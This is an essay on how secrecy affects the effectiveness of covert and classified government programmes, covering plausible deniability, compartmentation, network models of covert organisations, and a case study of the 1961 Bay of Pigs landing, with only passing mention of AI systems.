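# Secrecy and Operational Effectiveness in Covert and Classified AI Programmes

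## What covert, clandestine and classified mean, and how effectiveness is judged

Governments run some programmes in secret to surprise an enemy, protect a source or escape blame. Such programmes have included coups, propaganda campaigns, spy planes and the atomic bomb, and they now include artificial intelligence systems for soldiers and intelligence officers. Secrecy usually hampers the team doing the work, which may get older equipment or fewer people, skip its full rehearsal, or have no outside critic to spot a mistake. These problems can lower a programme's operational effectiveness, meaning how far it achieves the task its sponsor set, leaving aside any political damage. Some of them come with any secret, while others arise because the sponsor hid the wrong thing or hid it from people who could have helped. Telling them apart requires precise terms, because officials use several words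 for secrecy that sound alike but mean different things.

### Covert, clandestine and classified

A covert action has visible effects and a hidden sponsor. In 1953 Iranians could see that their prime minister, Mohammad Mossadeq, had fallen, but the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) kept secret that it had helped to organise the coup. US law similarly defines covert action as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad where the government intends that its role will not "be apparent or acknowledged publicly", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2022).

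A clandestine activity is meant to go unnoticed. An intelligence officer who recruits an informant in a foreign ministry has succeeded if the ministry never finds out. In *A Matter of Trust*, the Pentagon historian Warner (2019) writes that a covert action has a visible effect but a hidden sponsor, while both the cause and the effect of a clandestine action should stay hidden. Much of the work of American intelligence agencies and the Pentagon is clandestine, but only a small part of it is covert action (NDU Press, 2019). A single operation can be both at different moments. The 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan had to go unnoticed until the troops arrived, but it was legally a covert action, and the US government acknowledged it afterwards.

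"Classified" describes information and programmes that only people with a security clearance may lawfully see. Covert actions are nearly always classified, but most classified programmes are not covert, and their existence may be public. The US Air Force, for example, flies its B-2 bomber over football stadiums but classifies the details of how it appears on radar.

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out when American officials may classify information. An official has to be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security. The level depends on how severe that damage would be: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". Officials with significant doubt about whether to classify something should leave it unclassified, and those with significant doubt about the level should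 choose the lower one. The order also forbids classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to spare a person or agency embarrassment, which would protect a programme's managers without helping the programme do its task.

These differences matter because a sponsor rarely hides the same thing from everybody. In the mid-1960s Britain ran a covert campaign against Egyptian interests in Yemen. *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) recounts that Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, knew enough about it to send the people in charge a Christmas card. Britain's denials were meant for other audiences, including the House of Commons and the United Nations. Similarly, the Nixon administration hid the 1969 bombing of Cambodia from the American public and most of Congress, although the people being bombed knew about it.

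Sometimes a government hides a plan from its own senior officials. The State Department's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions* records that in 1970 President Nixon told the CIA's director to promote a coup against Salvador Allende in Chile and to bypass the 40 Committee, which approved covert operations. Whether an operation is labelled covert or clandestine also affects who in Congress hears of it, and when. For a covert action, the government normally tells the intelligence committees in advance. For a clandestine military operation, it normally tells the armed services committees, often after the operation has started.

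Classified AI programmes today include those in which American defence and intelligence agencies use commercial models on classified networks, which are government computer networks cut off from the internet. This use is classified even where the contracts are public. An AI programme would be covert in the strict sense only if people could see its effects and a government concealed its part in them. An example would be an online influence campaign that language models ran through accounts the government disowned.

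### Plausible deniability

In June 1948 the US National Security Council directed the CIA to carry out covert operations, which it defined as operations planned so that, if they came to light, the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them". Plausible deniability originally meant the state's ability to deny its role believably. This requirement shapes an operation from the start, because an agency that may have to disown a raid cannot easily send its own country's newest aircraft or troops in uniform.

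A different form of deniability protects the leader: the state may have to admit the act, but the president or prime minister can still claim not to have known. The Church Committee's *Covert Action as a Vehicle for Foreign Policy Implementation*, part of a 1975 US Senate inquiry into intelligence abuses, traced how officials had widened the doctrine from hiding American involvement to hiding decisions by the president and senior staff. People spoke in euphemisms, and subordinates withheld information so that their superiors could deny knowing it. The committees that approved covert action acted as "circuit breakers", keeping the subject out of the Oval Office. The Church Committee saw two dangers in this. A president might order something through a hint that left no trace, or he might miss someone else's hint and never learn what the CIA was doing in his name.

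Planners give up equipment, numbers and open support in the field so that a state can deny involvement in an operation. Protecting a leader's denial of knowledge instead means keeping information from the top, where someone has to judge the plan. A captured pilot, a serial number or a curious reporter can expose the state's involvement, while a president's claim of ignorance usually fails only when an insider talks or a document surfaces. That makes ignorance tempting, but it conflicts with democratic control because it leaves nobody answerable. A president can still deceive a foreign government after signing an order and briefing a few legislators. Since 1974 Congress has required the president to approve each covert action personally, which removed much of the legal room for such ignorance.

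Cormac and Aldrich doubt that "plausible deniability" was ever as plausible as the phrase implies. In their account, many operations that historians treat as successes were apparent but unacknowledged. The target knew who was responsible, and journalists often did too, but the sponsor declined to say so. By 1964 British officials distinguished "untraceable" operations, in which nobody would suspect Britain or at worst nobody could prove its part, from "deniable" ones, in which there might be decent evidence but ministers judged that they could still deny it in public. A denial that nobody believes can still signal resolve to an opponent without forcing that opponent to escalate, provided both sides would rather keep up the pretence.

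If Cormac and Aldrich are right, some sponsors have given up more than they needed to for secrecy. Making an operation untraceable requires far greater sacrifices than leaving it unacknowledged, and a planner who insists on the first when the second would be enough weakens the operation for no benefit. However, as Cormac and Aldrich acknowledge, operations that really were untraceable may never have reached the archives, so the known cases probably overstate how often deniability was a fiction.

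### Compartments and special access programmes

Managers of secret programmes usually practise compartmentation, which means splitting the secret so that each person knows only the part their job requires (the need-to-know rule). A technician may mix the coating for an aircraft without learning where the aircraft will fly, so a foreign spy who recruits the technician can't get the route from them. But the technician also can't warn anybody that the coating will peel in the climate there. Theories of secret organisations are meant to explain this kind of loss.

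The United States applies the rule most strictly in special access programmes, which limit access more tightly than their classification level alone requires. Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), the Pentagon uses this protection when a statute requires it, or when particular information is exceptionally threatened or vulnerable and ordinary security is not enough. A programme can contain compartments, sub-compartments and projects, each with its own access list.

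The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, describes three grades of programme sensitivity. The government may admit that an "acknowledged" programme exists. The existence of an "unacknowledged" programme is classified, as it once was for Timber Wind, a project to build a nuclear rocket. The Pentagon must report both kinds to Congress, but it may inform only eight senior members of the defence committees about a "waived" programme.

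Pentagon officials know that restricting access to information about a weapon can defeat its purpose, because military planners cannot include a weapon they have not heard of. The Pentagon's 2024 policy calls for planners to be told about protected capabilities promptly once these become relevant to the commands that would fight a war.

Compartments also make oversight harder, meaning the checking of a programme by people who do not run it. The Church Committee described a senior CIA officer whose task was to develop a capability for assassination. The officials who approved covert operations did not review that task, even though he answered to nearly the same group on other matters. Review of ordinary projects was limited too. The State Department's historians cite an estimate that, of several thousand CIA projects after 1961, the approving committees considered only 14 per cent individually.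 The CIA itself judged the rest to be low-cost and low-risk.

### Why success is hard to agree on

The same historians write that administrations have always had difficulty judging how effective covert action is, partly because of security and partly because it is hard to separate the effects of an American initiative from those of other causes. People also disagree about what to count, even when the facts come out.

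A campaign of hidden online propaganda shows the difference between output and outcome. By the end of the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation with close ties to Vladimir Putin's government, could reach millions of Americans through its social media accounts. That reach was the campaign's output, and the outcome is harder to judge. Warner writes that nobody can know how many votes the accounts swayed, or whether they swayed any, and thinks the operators mainly wanted Americans to argue with one another. The campaign is therefore unproven as a way to sway votes but looks rather effective at causing arguments, although Americans already had plenty to argue about.

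*What constitutes successful covert action?*, by Cormac, Walton and Van Puyvelde, warns that a preference for countable results can push agencies towards easy successes. It adds that exaggerating what Russia achieved in 2016 helps the Kremlin.

An operation can also succeed operationally but fail politically, or the reverse. A government may secretly help a candidate win a foreign election, only for the winner to be discredited as a puppet when the help is exposed. Conversely, Cormac and Aldrich report that President Kennedy's approval rating rose to 82 per cent after the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba in 1961, though that is no reason to call the landing effective.

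Judgements of effectiveness also depend on how long after an operation its effects are counted. The 1953 coup in Iran achieved its purpose of removing Mossadeq, but critics trace later harm to it. Judging whether it brought enough stability during the Cold War to outweigh any harm that followed requires estimating what would have happened in Iran without the coup.

Cormac and colleagues conclude that success is a label rather than an objective fact. An operation becomes a success when influential observers say it met its goals, their verdict lasts, and few people object to the methods or the political consequences. They examine the CIA's supposed golden age, from the Italian election of 1948 through the coups in Iran and Guatemala, and note that almost everyone involved had a reason to believe the CIA was powerful. The belief reassured Americans, gave critics a villain, and gave governments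 in the target countries somebody to blame for failures at home.

This argument is persuasive for coups and elections, where army officers, voters and open diplomacy all affect the result. It is much less persuasive for tasks with a physical result, because whether an aircraft reached its altitude, or a raiding party arrived with enough working helicopters, does not depend on who describes it. Whether a programme achieved its assigned task is therefore the safer measure for comparing secret programmes, with political and later effects assessed separately. The measure is still imperfect, because sponsors sometimes set vague tasks or change them halfway.

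### Questions for comparing cases

Secret programmes can be compared by asking what the sponsor hid and from whom, what it gave up to keep the secret, what it gained from the secrecy, and whether a more open approach would have worked better.

Warner argues that a covert action has to stay small to stay covert. Once it grows past a certain size, somebody notices, and the sponsor ends up with both failure and notoriety. He also argues that secrecy is often needed only until the decisive moment. In the spring of 1945, small teams of officers secretly negotiated the surrender of German forces in northern Italy. A leak could have wrecked the talks, and a larger delegation could have added little that was worth that risk. The surrender involved great numbers of troops, so it had to become public when it took effect, a week before the end of the war in Europe. By then secrecy was no longer useful,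 and it had done little to hamper the talks.

Nixon's order on Chile was different, because hiding the American role from Chileans did not require hiding the plan from the 40 Committee. The first kind of secrecy was the point of a covert operation, and it brought some loss of scale and openness. The second reduced the number of people who could leak, but the committee's officials handled covert plans as part of their job, and in the 1960s State Department objections in its predecessor had changed or stopped CIA proposals. By excluding the committee, Nixon gave up that check. Plotters fatally shot the Chilean army's commander, General René Schneider, in an attempted kidnapping, and Allende took office anyway. Nobody can show that the committee would have prevented this.

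The Chilean case suggests a way to tell unavoidable losses of effectiveness from those caused by poor design. A loss is unavoidable when whatever the sponsor gave up would have revealed the secret to the people it was being kept from, as marked American aircraft would have in a raid that Washington meant to disown. Poor design is the cause when the sponsor shuts out people who could have been told at little risk, hides what the adversary already knows, or keeps a secret after it has stopped being useful. Many losses fall between the two, because each additional person with access adds some risk, and planners have to weigh that risk before they know the outcome.

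New technology may reduce a drawback of secrecy that was once unavoidable. Warner's rule that covert action must stay small held for centuries, but he thinks the internet may be loosening it, since a hidden sponsor can now reach millions of people cheaply.

The hardest question to answer is how a more open course would have turned out, because the sponsor did not take it. The best evidence is usually an alternative that planners considered and rejected, or a later stage of the same programme in which the sponsor relaxed the secrecy. Much of this evidence comes from official inquiries, which mostly follow disasters. Investigators know, as the planners did not, which missing rehearsal or absent expert turned out to matter, and they seldom examine operations in which the same shortcuts did no harm.

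## How secrecy makes organisations less efficient: theory and network studies

Official inquiries usually judge secrecy after a failure, but sociologists, economists and network researchers have tried to predict how it affects an organisation. Most expect it to slow communication, worsen advice or weaken control. Governments rarely open their secret programmes to researchers, so much of the data comes from price-fixers, drug smugglers and terrorists.

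### Simmel and Weber

The German sociologist Georg Simmel published an early account, "The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies", in 1906. Members of a secret society depend on one another's silence as well as on one another's work, so the society has to put effort into testing and training people before it can trust them. One of Simmel's examples was the Druids of Gaul, whose novices could spend twenty years memorising sacred songs instead of writing them down. Simmel thought this slow training got novices used to keeping quiet before they knew anything worth betraying. He also noticed that secret societies tend towards strict hierarchy, sometimes under leaders whom the ordinary members cannot identify. Such members cannot easily tell a leader that a plan is wrong.

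Max Weber, another founder of sociology, called the official secret an invention of bureaucracy in *Economy and Society*, published in the early 1920s after his death. Government officials gain power from knowing what outsiders do not, so they hide their knowledge and intentions wherever they can. Weber accepted that armies and diplomats have real reasons for some secrets. But he thought that officials, out of an interest in power, kept far more secret than those reasons required, and that a badly informed parliament suited them. If he was right, badly designed secrecy is often no accident, because it benefits the people who design it.

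### Advice, errors and duplicated work

The need-to-know rule requires someone to decide who needs a secret before the work has shown whose knowledge matters. The 9/11 Commission criticised American intelligence agencies for assuming that they could know this in advance. A manager can ask a cleared engineer about a problem the manager has noticed, but it is harder to deal with a problem that only an uncleared specialist would have noticed.

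Mistakes also last longer when few people look for them. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but leave the police a way to listen. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed it and kept its encryption algorithm classified. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype and found that users could keep the encryption but block police access. The chip checked the access data with a code of only 16 bits, so a computer could find fake data that passed the check by trial and error. The algorithm held up well after the NSA declassified it in 1998, so closed review had worked for that part of the design.

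Secrecy can also lead people to do the same work twice. In the early 1970s mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange encrypted messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept the work secret and found little use for it at the time. Academics in the United States discovered the same ideas a few years later and published them. Their version became a foundation of secure communication on the internet. GCHQ did not acknowledge its discovery until 1997.

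Officials may also use secrecy to escape criticism, as Weber expected. After a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948, widows of civilian engineers on board sued the government. It refused to hand over the accident report because the aircraft had been testing secret equipment, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1953. When relatives read the declassified report decades later, they found criticism of the aircraft's maintenance and no technical description of the secret equipment. A federal appeals court still declined in 2005 to find that the government had deceived the Supreme Court, reasoning that even minor details might have helped an enemy. Even with the document, outsiders often cannot tell whether an official was being cautious or hiding a mistake.

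### Controlling people in secret

In *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro explains why secrecy weakens a leader's control. Terrorist leaders want violence that serves a political aim, and want their money spent on it. Some of their recruits prefer more violence or different targets, and others steal. Leaders can respond as any manager would, by demanding reports and receipts and punishing people who break the rules. But police and soldiers can intercept or capture these records. Al-Qaeda in Iraq kept payrolls and expense records, and American forces seized many of them. A leader who stops asking for records is safer but knows less about what subordinates are doing.

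Al-Qaeda's later history fits this argument. According to *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019), the group gave up its company-like chain of command under pressure after 2001 and encouraged affiliates to act independently. This made it harder to destroy but also allowed affiliates to turn against the centre, and the group that became Islamic State began as an affiliate.

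Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006), in *How to Organize Crime*, use an economic model to ask who in a criminal organisation should know about whom. Sharing information helps members cooperate but leaves them more exposed to the police. The best arrangement may be a hierarchy or a set of separate cells, depending on how the police work. Nasution and Elfida (2013), in *Terrorist Network*, summarise the hierarchy as one in which the person investigators are least likely to find sits at the top, with links to the members they are most likely to find.

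A leader can also hide behind other people. Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2021), in *How Members of Covert Networks Conceal the Identities of Their Leaders*, note that a leader who cut every contact would be well hidden but unable to lead. They design a network in which an inner circle of "captains" passes on the leader's influence. Each captain has more or shorter connections than the leader, so an analyst looking for the best-connected person finds a captain first.

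A government agency can control its staff more easily than a terrorist group can, because it can keep records in a guarded building, pay regular salaries and prosecute employees who steal. But Shapiro's problem returns when officials avoid written orders so that a president can deny knowing about an operation. The president then has as much trouble as a terrorist leader finding out what subordinates are doing.

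### A model of secrecy and communication

*The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks* (Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, 2009) expresses the conflict between secrecy and communication as a formula. It represents an organisation as a network, with a dot for each person and a line between any two people who communicate directly. Each network gets one score for ease of communication and one for secrecy, and the best network has the highest product of the two. A network with no secrecy therefore scores zero, however well its members communicate.

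The communication score depends on how many steps a message needs to get from one person to another. For n people, it is n(n − 1) divided by the sum of the shortest distances from every person to every other person. If everybody can talk directly to everybody else, each distance is one step and the score is 1. The score falls as messages pass through more people.

The secrecy score is the share of the network that investigators can expect to miss after they catch one member. In the simplest version, each of the n members is equally likely to be caught, and each of the caught member's direct contacts is then exposed with probability p. Catching a member with d contacts therefore leaves an expected fraction (n − 1 − pd)/n of the network hidden, and the secrecy score is the average of these fractions across all members.

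Suppose seven people plan an operation and p is 1, so a caught member exposes every direct contact. In a star, one person in the middle talks to six others, who do not talk to one another. If investigators catch one of the six, they also find the person in the middle, and the other five stay hidden. If they catch the person in the middle, they find everybody. The average share that stays hidden is 30/49, or about 0.61. Messages between outer members take two steps, which gives a communication score of 7/12, or about 0.58. The product of the hidden share and the communication score is 5/14, or about 0.36.

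In a ring of seven people, each person talks to two neighbours. Any arrest exposes three people and leaves four hidden, so secrecy is 4/7. Messages travel up to three steps, and communication scores 1/2. The product of the two scores is 2/7, or about 0.29. In a fully connected group, one arrest exposes everybody, so secrecy and the product are both zero.

The ranking changes if investigators are worse at tracing contacts. The last column below shows the products when a caught member has only a one-in-four chance of exposing each contact.

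| Network of seven people | Secrecy, all contacts exposed | Ease of communication | Product, all contacts exposed | Product, one contact in four exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Ring | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Fully connected | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 |

The fully connected group is now the best by a wide margin. Full connection is best when p is below 1/2, and the star is best when p is above it. Nasution and Elfida give the same threshold for networks of any size.

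The scores so far assume that every member is equally likely to be caught. The documentation for *R/secrecy.R*, a program that calculates these scores, describes this as reasonable at the start of an operation, since investigators later become more likely to notice the people with the most contacts. When Lindelauf and colleagues account for this change, the star scores worse because its central member is both the easiest to find and the most damaging to lose. With seven people and all contacts exposed, its product falls to about 0.26, below the ring's 0.29. The best networks are then rings or wheels with some extra links.

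The model supports compartmentation only when an adversary who finds one person can easily find the rest. Otherwise, separating people wastes effort. But the model measures efficiency only by the length of message paths. It leaves out whether any of the seven people know the job and how much harm a leak would do. Multiplying the scores also gives secrecy and communication equal weight, which a planner might reasonably reject if discovery would make the operation worthless.

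Cutting contacts between members can make an organisation both less efficient and less safe. Information then has to pass through more hands, which the sociologist Crossley notes slows it down, can distort it and creates more chances for someone to intercept it. A dense network can also help its members to trust and watch one another, although a defector from it does more damage.

### What real secret networks look like

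The best-known study of a secret business network concerns US manufacturers of heavy electrical equipment, including General Electric and Westinghouse, that secretly agreed on prices in the 1950s. In February 1961 a judge in Philadelphia sent seven executives to jail, gave 23 others suspended sentences and fined the companies nearly $2 million in total, according to Reason's *The Great Electrical Equipment Conspiracy*.

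In 1993, Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner used archival records of the case to reconstruct who had communicated with whom in three of the conspiracies, which covered switchgear, transformers and turbines. Turbines were complicated products, and agreeing on their prices took more information than agreeing on routine orders for the other two. According to Open Science ASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”*, Baker and Faulkner found that the turbine conspiracy was the most centralised, while the other two had a looser, two-tier structure that kept senior executives at a distance from routine dealings. Research on lawful organisations had suggested the opposite pattern, in which people handle complicated work best in a decentralised network and simple work best in a centralised one.

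Baker and Faulkner then tested what made a guilty verdict more likely. Having many contacts in the conspiracy mattered most, followed by belonging to a decentralised conspiracy. Top executives were at greater risk in the centralised turbine conspiracy, and middle managers were also more likely to be convicted. They concluded that the conspirators had not organised themselves as an efficient lawful business would. However, they measured communication and convictions, not how much money the turbine makers lost through their choice of structure, so the study is better evidence that secrecy changes organisations than that it makes them fail.

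In *How a cartel operates*, Ponce and Roldán (2017) used European Commission data to reconstruct the contacts among makers of graphite electrodes in a European cartel. This network also had few links compared with the number possible, and they suggest that the cartel's designers limited communication for safety. Its structure was decentralised, though, which shows that conspirators with the same need for secrecy can organise in different ways.

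In "The efficiency/security trade-off in criminal networks" (2007), Carlo Morselli, Cynthia Giguère and Katia Petit proposed an explanation for such differences. They compared a drug-trafficking network with the network around the September 11 hijackers, and argued that the differences depend mainly on how soon a group has to act. Traffickers need regular deliveries and income, so they put efficiency first and build a core of busy, well-connected people, surrounded by others who partly protect it. Terrorists can wait years for one attack, so they put security first and do without such a core.

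That comparison rests on two networks that differed in far more than timing, and the records of them are uneven. Krebs (2002), in *Mapping Networks of Terrorist Cells*, mapped the hijackers' contacts from public sources after the attacks and called the result incomplete. Drug networks can leave much better evidence. Morselli and Petit (2007), in *Law-Enforcement Disruption of a Drug Importation Network*, used communications intercepted during a two-year investigation in Montreal, in which the police seized 11 shipments but arrested nobody until the end.

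Other terrorist cells do not form patient, sparse networks. The 2019 review describes research on cells that attacked five places in South East Asia and Madrid. All of them became denser as the attack approached, and they did little to reorganise for secrecy. The researchers suggest that groups that feel safe concentrate on the attack because reorganising takes time and effort.

The group that bombed nightclubs in Bali in 2002 was also tightly connected. Police who caught one member might have found the whole cell and stopped the attack. *Emerging Trends in Social Network Analysis of Terrorism and Counterterrorism* reports that Stuart Koschade compared four cells that operated in or against Australia and found that those that put efficiency before secrecy were more successful. Four cells is a very small sample, and the police may have been watching the successful ones less closely. Lindelauf's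 model would then explain both their density and their success, since full connection is best where detection is unlikely.

### Weapons that cannot deter and policies that serve as cover

Secrecy may prevent an organisation from getting everything it wanted, even if the secret never leaks. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if the country is attacked, but the machine deters nobody because the Soviets have not yet announced it. Green and Long (2020) study real versions of this problem in *Conceal or Reveal?*. A state cannot impress anyone with a secret military capability unless it reveals it, but doing so helps an adversary to counter it. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated, and if they doubt that the adversary could respond effectively.

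Their main case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recounts that the submarines at first had to approach the American coast because their missiles had a short range. As the missiles improved and Western navies got better at finding submarines, the Soviet navy kept them in protected waters near home. Holmes adds a drawback of secrecy unrelated to impressing an adversary: a weapon may perform badly if its crews have never practised with it in realistic conditions. He also points out that a state can often show what a weapon does while hiding how it works.

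Secrecy can also lead a government to put resources into a public policy that it expects to fail. In *Cover Stories*, Joseph and Malis (2026) start with an observer who sees a foreign government fall and knows that Washington wanted it to. If nothing else explains the fall, the observer will suspect the CIA even without a leaked document. Sanctions or diplomatic pressure provide another explanation.

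As a hypothetical example, suppose the public thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the government has launched a covert operation. The operation would succeed 60 per cent of the time and leak 20 per cent of the time, and the foreign leader would fall by chance 10 per cent of the time. If the leader falls, nothing leaks and the government has taken no public action, the public should put the probability of a covert operation at about 67 per cent. If the government has also imposed sanctions that people believe would work half the time, the figure falls to about 35 per cent. This holds even if the sanctions do not work, as long as the public does not know that they do not.

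Better secrecy can therefore create suspicion. If the same operation had a 90 per cent chance of leaking, people who saw no leak should put the probability of a covert operation at only about 20 per cent, even without sanctions. In Joseph and Malis's full model, leaders use ineffective public policies as cover only when exposure is unlikely, and they avoid covert action altogether when exposure is very likely.

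Joseph and Malis apply the model to the CIA operation that helped to remove President Jacobo Arbenz of Guatemala in 1954. They argue that the Eisenhower administration took public measures that its own officials thought ineffective, and that observers at the time found the resulting story convincing. Joseph and Malis acknowledge that governments have other reasons to combine open and secret pressure. An official might expect sanctions to do little and still want them in case the coup failed, so it is difficult to say how much of the public policy was adopted to keep the operation secret.

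### When secrecy helps

Small, closed teams can work faster than large, open ones. A team of seven has 21 pairs of people who might need to talk to each other, while a team of 70 has 2,415. The software engineer Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late project makes it later, partly because everyone has more people to talk to. A secret team may also escape lobbying, press attention and repeated requests for progress reports. However, most of these benefits come from being small and left alone, which is sometimes possible in an open programme too. They are a reason for secrecy only where a government could not protect a small team by other means.

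Surprise is different because it depends on the adversary's ignorance. William McRaven, who later commanded the raid on Osama bin Laden, studied eight special operations in *Spec Ops* (1995) to explain how small forces beat larger or well-defended ones. He argued that they succeed with a simple plan that they conceal carefully, rehearse repeatedly and realistically, and carry out with surprise and speed. Concealment and rehearsal can conflict, because a full rehearsal brings together many people and machines that somebody might notice. A planner who cancels it to protect surprise loses practice that McRaven thought helped these operations succeed.

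Secrecy can also gain time in a longer competition. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that hiding a new military system delays an adversary's response. A state can also deliberately reveal a little about a weapon so that the adversary spends money defending against something it only partly understands.

### What the theories predict

If Lindelauf and colleagues are right, separating people should help most where an adversary can trace their contacts. Scientists at a guarded site, such as a wartime weapons laboratory, should gain from talking freely to one another even when they may tell outsiders nothing. Similarly, units preparing for a raid would benefit from rehearsing together if the planners can find a place where the adversary is unlikely to see them.

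Shapiro's argument predicts that leaders who avoid keeping records will have trouble controlling operations and learning what went wrong. Weber's argument predicts that officials will keep hiding information from legislators, lawyers or their own experts after the adversary has discovered it.

Some results would count against these theories. If a programme brought in outside experts early and still made the same mistakes, that would suggest the task was simply hard. A programme that lost the element of surprise because one of those experts disclosed its plans would show that planners had some reason to want them excluded.

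## The Bay of Pigs landing, 1961: a plan reshaped for deniability

In April 1961 about 1,500 Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, on the south coast of Cuba, to overthrow Fidel Castro's government. The CIA had recruited, trained and armed them, and the US government meant to deny any part in the attack. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Jack Hawkins, a Marine colonel on loan to the CIA, had run the project's paramilitary staff. Sixteen days after the defeat he wrote *Record of Paramilitary Action Against the Castro Government of Cuba*, which listed what the planners had given up so that the United States could deny involvement (Hawkins, 1961). Other officials, some with different interests, soon examined the same decisions.

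### From guerrilla teams to an invasion

In March 1960, President Eisenhower approved the project, which aimed to replace Castro while avoiding "any appearance of U.S. intervention". The CIA would train small teams of exiles and slip them into Cuba to organise a resistance, and a council of exile politicians would take public responsibility. The US government could plausibly have disowned an operation of that size, because exiles could have found most of what a few men needed to land from a boat at night without its help.

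By the autumn this plan was failing. The Soviet bloc had shipped more than 40,000 tons of military equipment to Cuba, and Castro's police were catching the CIA's agents. In November the CIA began to build a much larger force, with tanks and its own bombers. The force would seize a piece of coast and hold it until Cubans rose against Castro, as the planners hoped they would. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, on 19 January 1961, the day before John F. Kennedy took office, Eisenhower recommended to him that the effort continue and accelerate. The project was now an amphibious invasion, but it still had to be deniable.

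On 15 April exile pilots in eight B-26 bombers attacked three Cuban airfields and destroyed an estimated half of Castro's air force. The invasion fleet was already close to the beaches when Kennedy cancelled the next strikes, due at dawn on 17 April. That morning Castro's remaining aircraft sank a ship carrying ten days' reserve supplies and drove a second aground, and the other ships put out to sea. The exiles fought on until they ran out of ammunition on the afternoon of 19 April.

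### Bases, pilots and aircraft

The State Department opposed training the exiles at unused military sites in the United States, and the Special Group, the committee that approved covert operations at the time, did not allow it, so the CIA used Guatemala instead. Its infantry camp was on a shelf of land on the side of a volcano and could comfortably hold about 200 men. The camp had no space for manoeuvres, and the trainees set up their mortars in the company street and fired them over the buildings. In the rainy season the road washed out. Hawkins asked for Army instructors in late October, but officials argued over the policy for so long that the 38 instructors did not arrive until 12 January.

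Training abroad did not even keep the operation secret. *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation*, by the CIA's inspector general (Kirkpatrick, 1961), noted that the Guatemalan air base lay beside a busy road and in view of a railway where trainloads of passengers often stopped. The CIA also trained some exiles on American soil, despite the rule against it, including tank crews at Fort Knox in Kentucky and a small landing force near New Orleans. Only the Guatemalan sites became known to the world, so the restriction gave the exiles a worse camp and made them easier to find.

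The Special Group also refused to let American contract pilots fly weapons to the resistance. Cuban crews flew the missions instead, and Hawkins counted 4 successes in 27 attempts. The CIA's agents reported that large numbers of Cubans were willing to fight. Hawkins thought better pilots could have armed them, and he called the failure to supply them critical.

Kirkpatrick, who counted 30 flights and the same four successes, found many causes for the failed drops besides deniability. Two CIA offices in separate buildings ran the flights without consulting each other and sent out conflicting orders. Most of the agents on the ground had no training in receiving a drop, and one set of coordinates was for a point in the sea. One agent asked for up to 1,500 pounds of weapons and sabotage supplies. He received about that weight of equipment, but not the items he had specified, plus 800 pounds of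 beans, 800 pounds of rice and 160 pounds of lard. He left Cuba to complain and refused any further deliveries. The CIA still recorded the drop as one of its four successes because the cargo had reached the right people. Deniability contributed to the failures because the rules kept American observers off the aircraft, where they might have corrected the crews' mistakes, but Americans on board could not have made up for bad coordinates or conflicting orders.

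The CIA also chose its bomber for deniability. The planners thought the AD-6, a US Navy attack aircraft, was better for the job than the B-26. But no Latin American government had any AD-6s, while several foreign air forces, including some in Latin America, flew the B-26, so a Cuban exile could plausibly have obtained one without American help. Castro had a few T-33 jet trainers, and Hawkins described the B-26 as virtually helpless against fighters.

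The bombers also had too far to fly. Attacks from Florida would have revealed American involvement, so the CIA based its aircraft at Puerto Cabezas in Nicaragua, about 500 miles from central Cuba. Planners had looked for a closer base, but Mexico offered an airfield for only 48 hours, and Britain would not lend the Bahamas for strikes that the United States was unwilling to launch from its own territory. A B-26 took about nine hours to fly back to Nicaragua, prepare for another mission and return to the target, and its pilot could fly only one mission a day. Hawkins estimated that crews could have flown two or three times as many missions from Florida, with fighters to protect them. On 17 April, eleven B-26s flew over the beachhead one after another. Three returned to base, four landed elsewhere and Castro's forces shot down the other four.

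In January the Special Group had let the CIA hire American pilots for combat but had put off deciding whether they could fly. By the night of 17 April the Cuban crews were exhausted. On 18 April two Americans volunteered, several Cuban crews followed, and together they destroyed several tanks and about twenty trucks full of troops. On 19 April Castro's jets shot down two bombers with American crews. Four American airmen died in the operation. Washington thus kept Americans out of the air battle while they might have affected the result, then risked exposing them when the landing was nearly lost.

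### From Trinidad to Zapata

Deniability also determined where the exiles landed. Hawkins's staff studied the Cuban coast for four months and chose the area around Trinidad, a town of 18,000 people about midway along the south coast. The area had good beaches, and the exiles could block the few approaches by destroying bridges. Anti-Castro guerrillas were already operating in the neighbouring Escambray Mountains. If the landing failed, the exiles could retreat there, and tanks could not follow them. Officers working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, independently picked the same area, and the Joint Chiefs assessed the plan favourably.

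The State Department objected that a dawn landing at Trinidad would look like an American invasion from the Second World War. Around 11 March Kennedy rejected the plan and asked for alternatives. The new landing was to be quieter, preferably at night. Trinidad's runway was too short for B-26s, and the exiles now had to capture an airfield that could take them, so that Washington could say the bombers attacking Castro were flying from Cuban soil.

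The planners spent about three days searching the coast again. The only suitable airstrips that they thought the exiles could capture and hold were on the Zapata peninsula, beside the Bay of Pigs. The Joint Chiefs ranked Zapata first of three hastily prepared alternatives, but they considered none of them as feasible as Trinidad or as likely to achieve its purpose.

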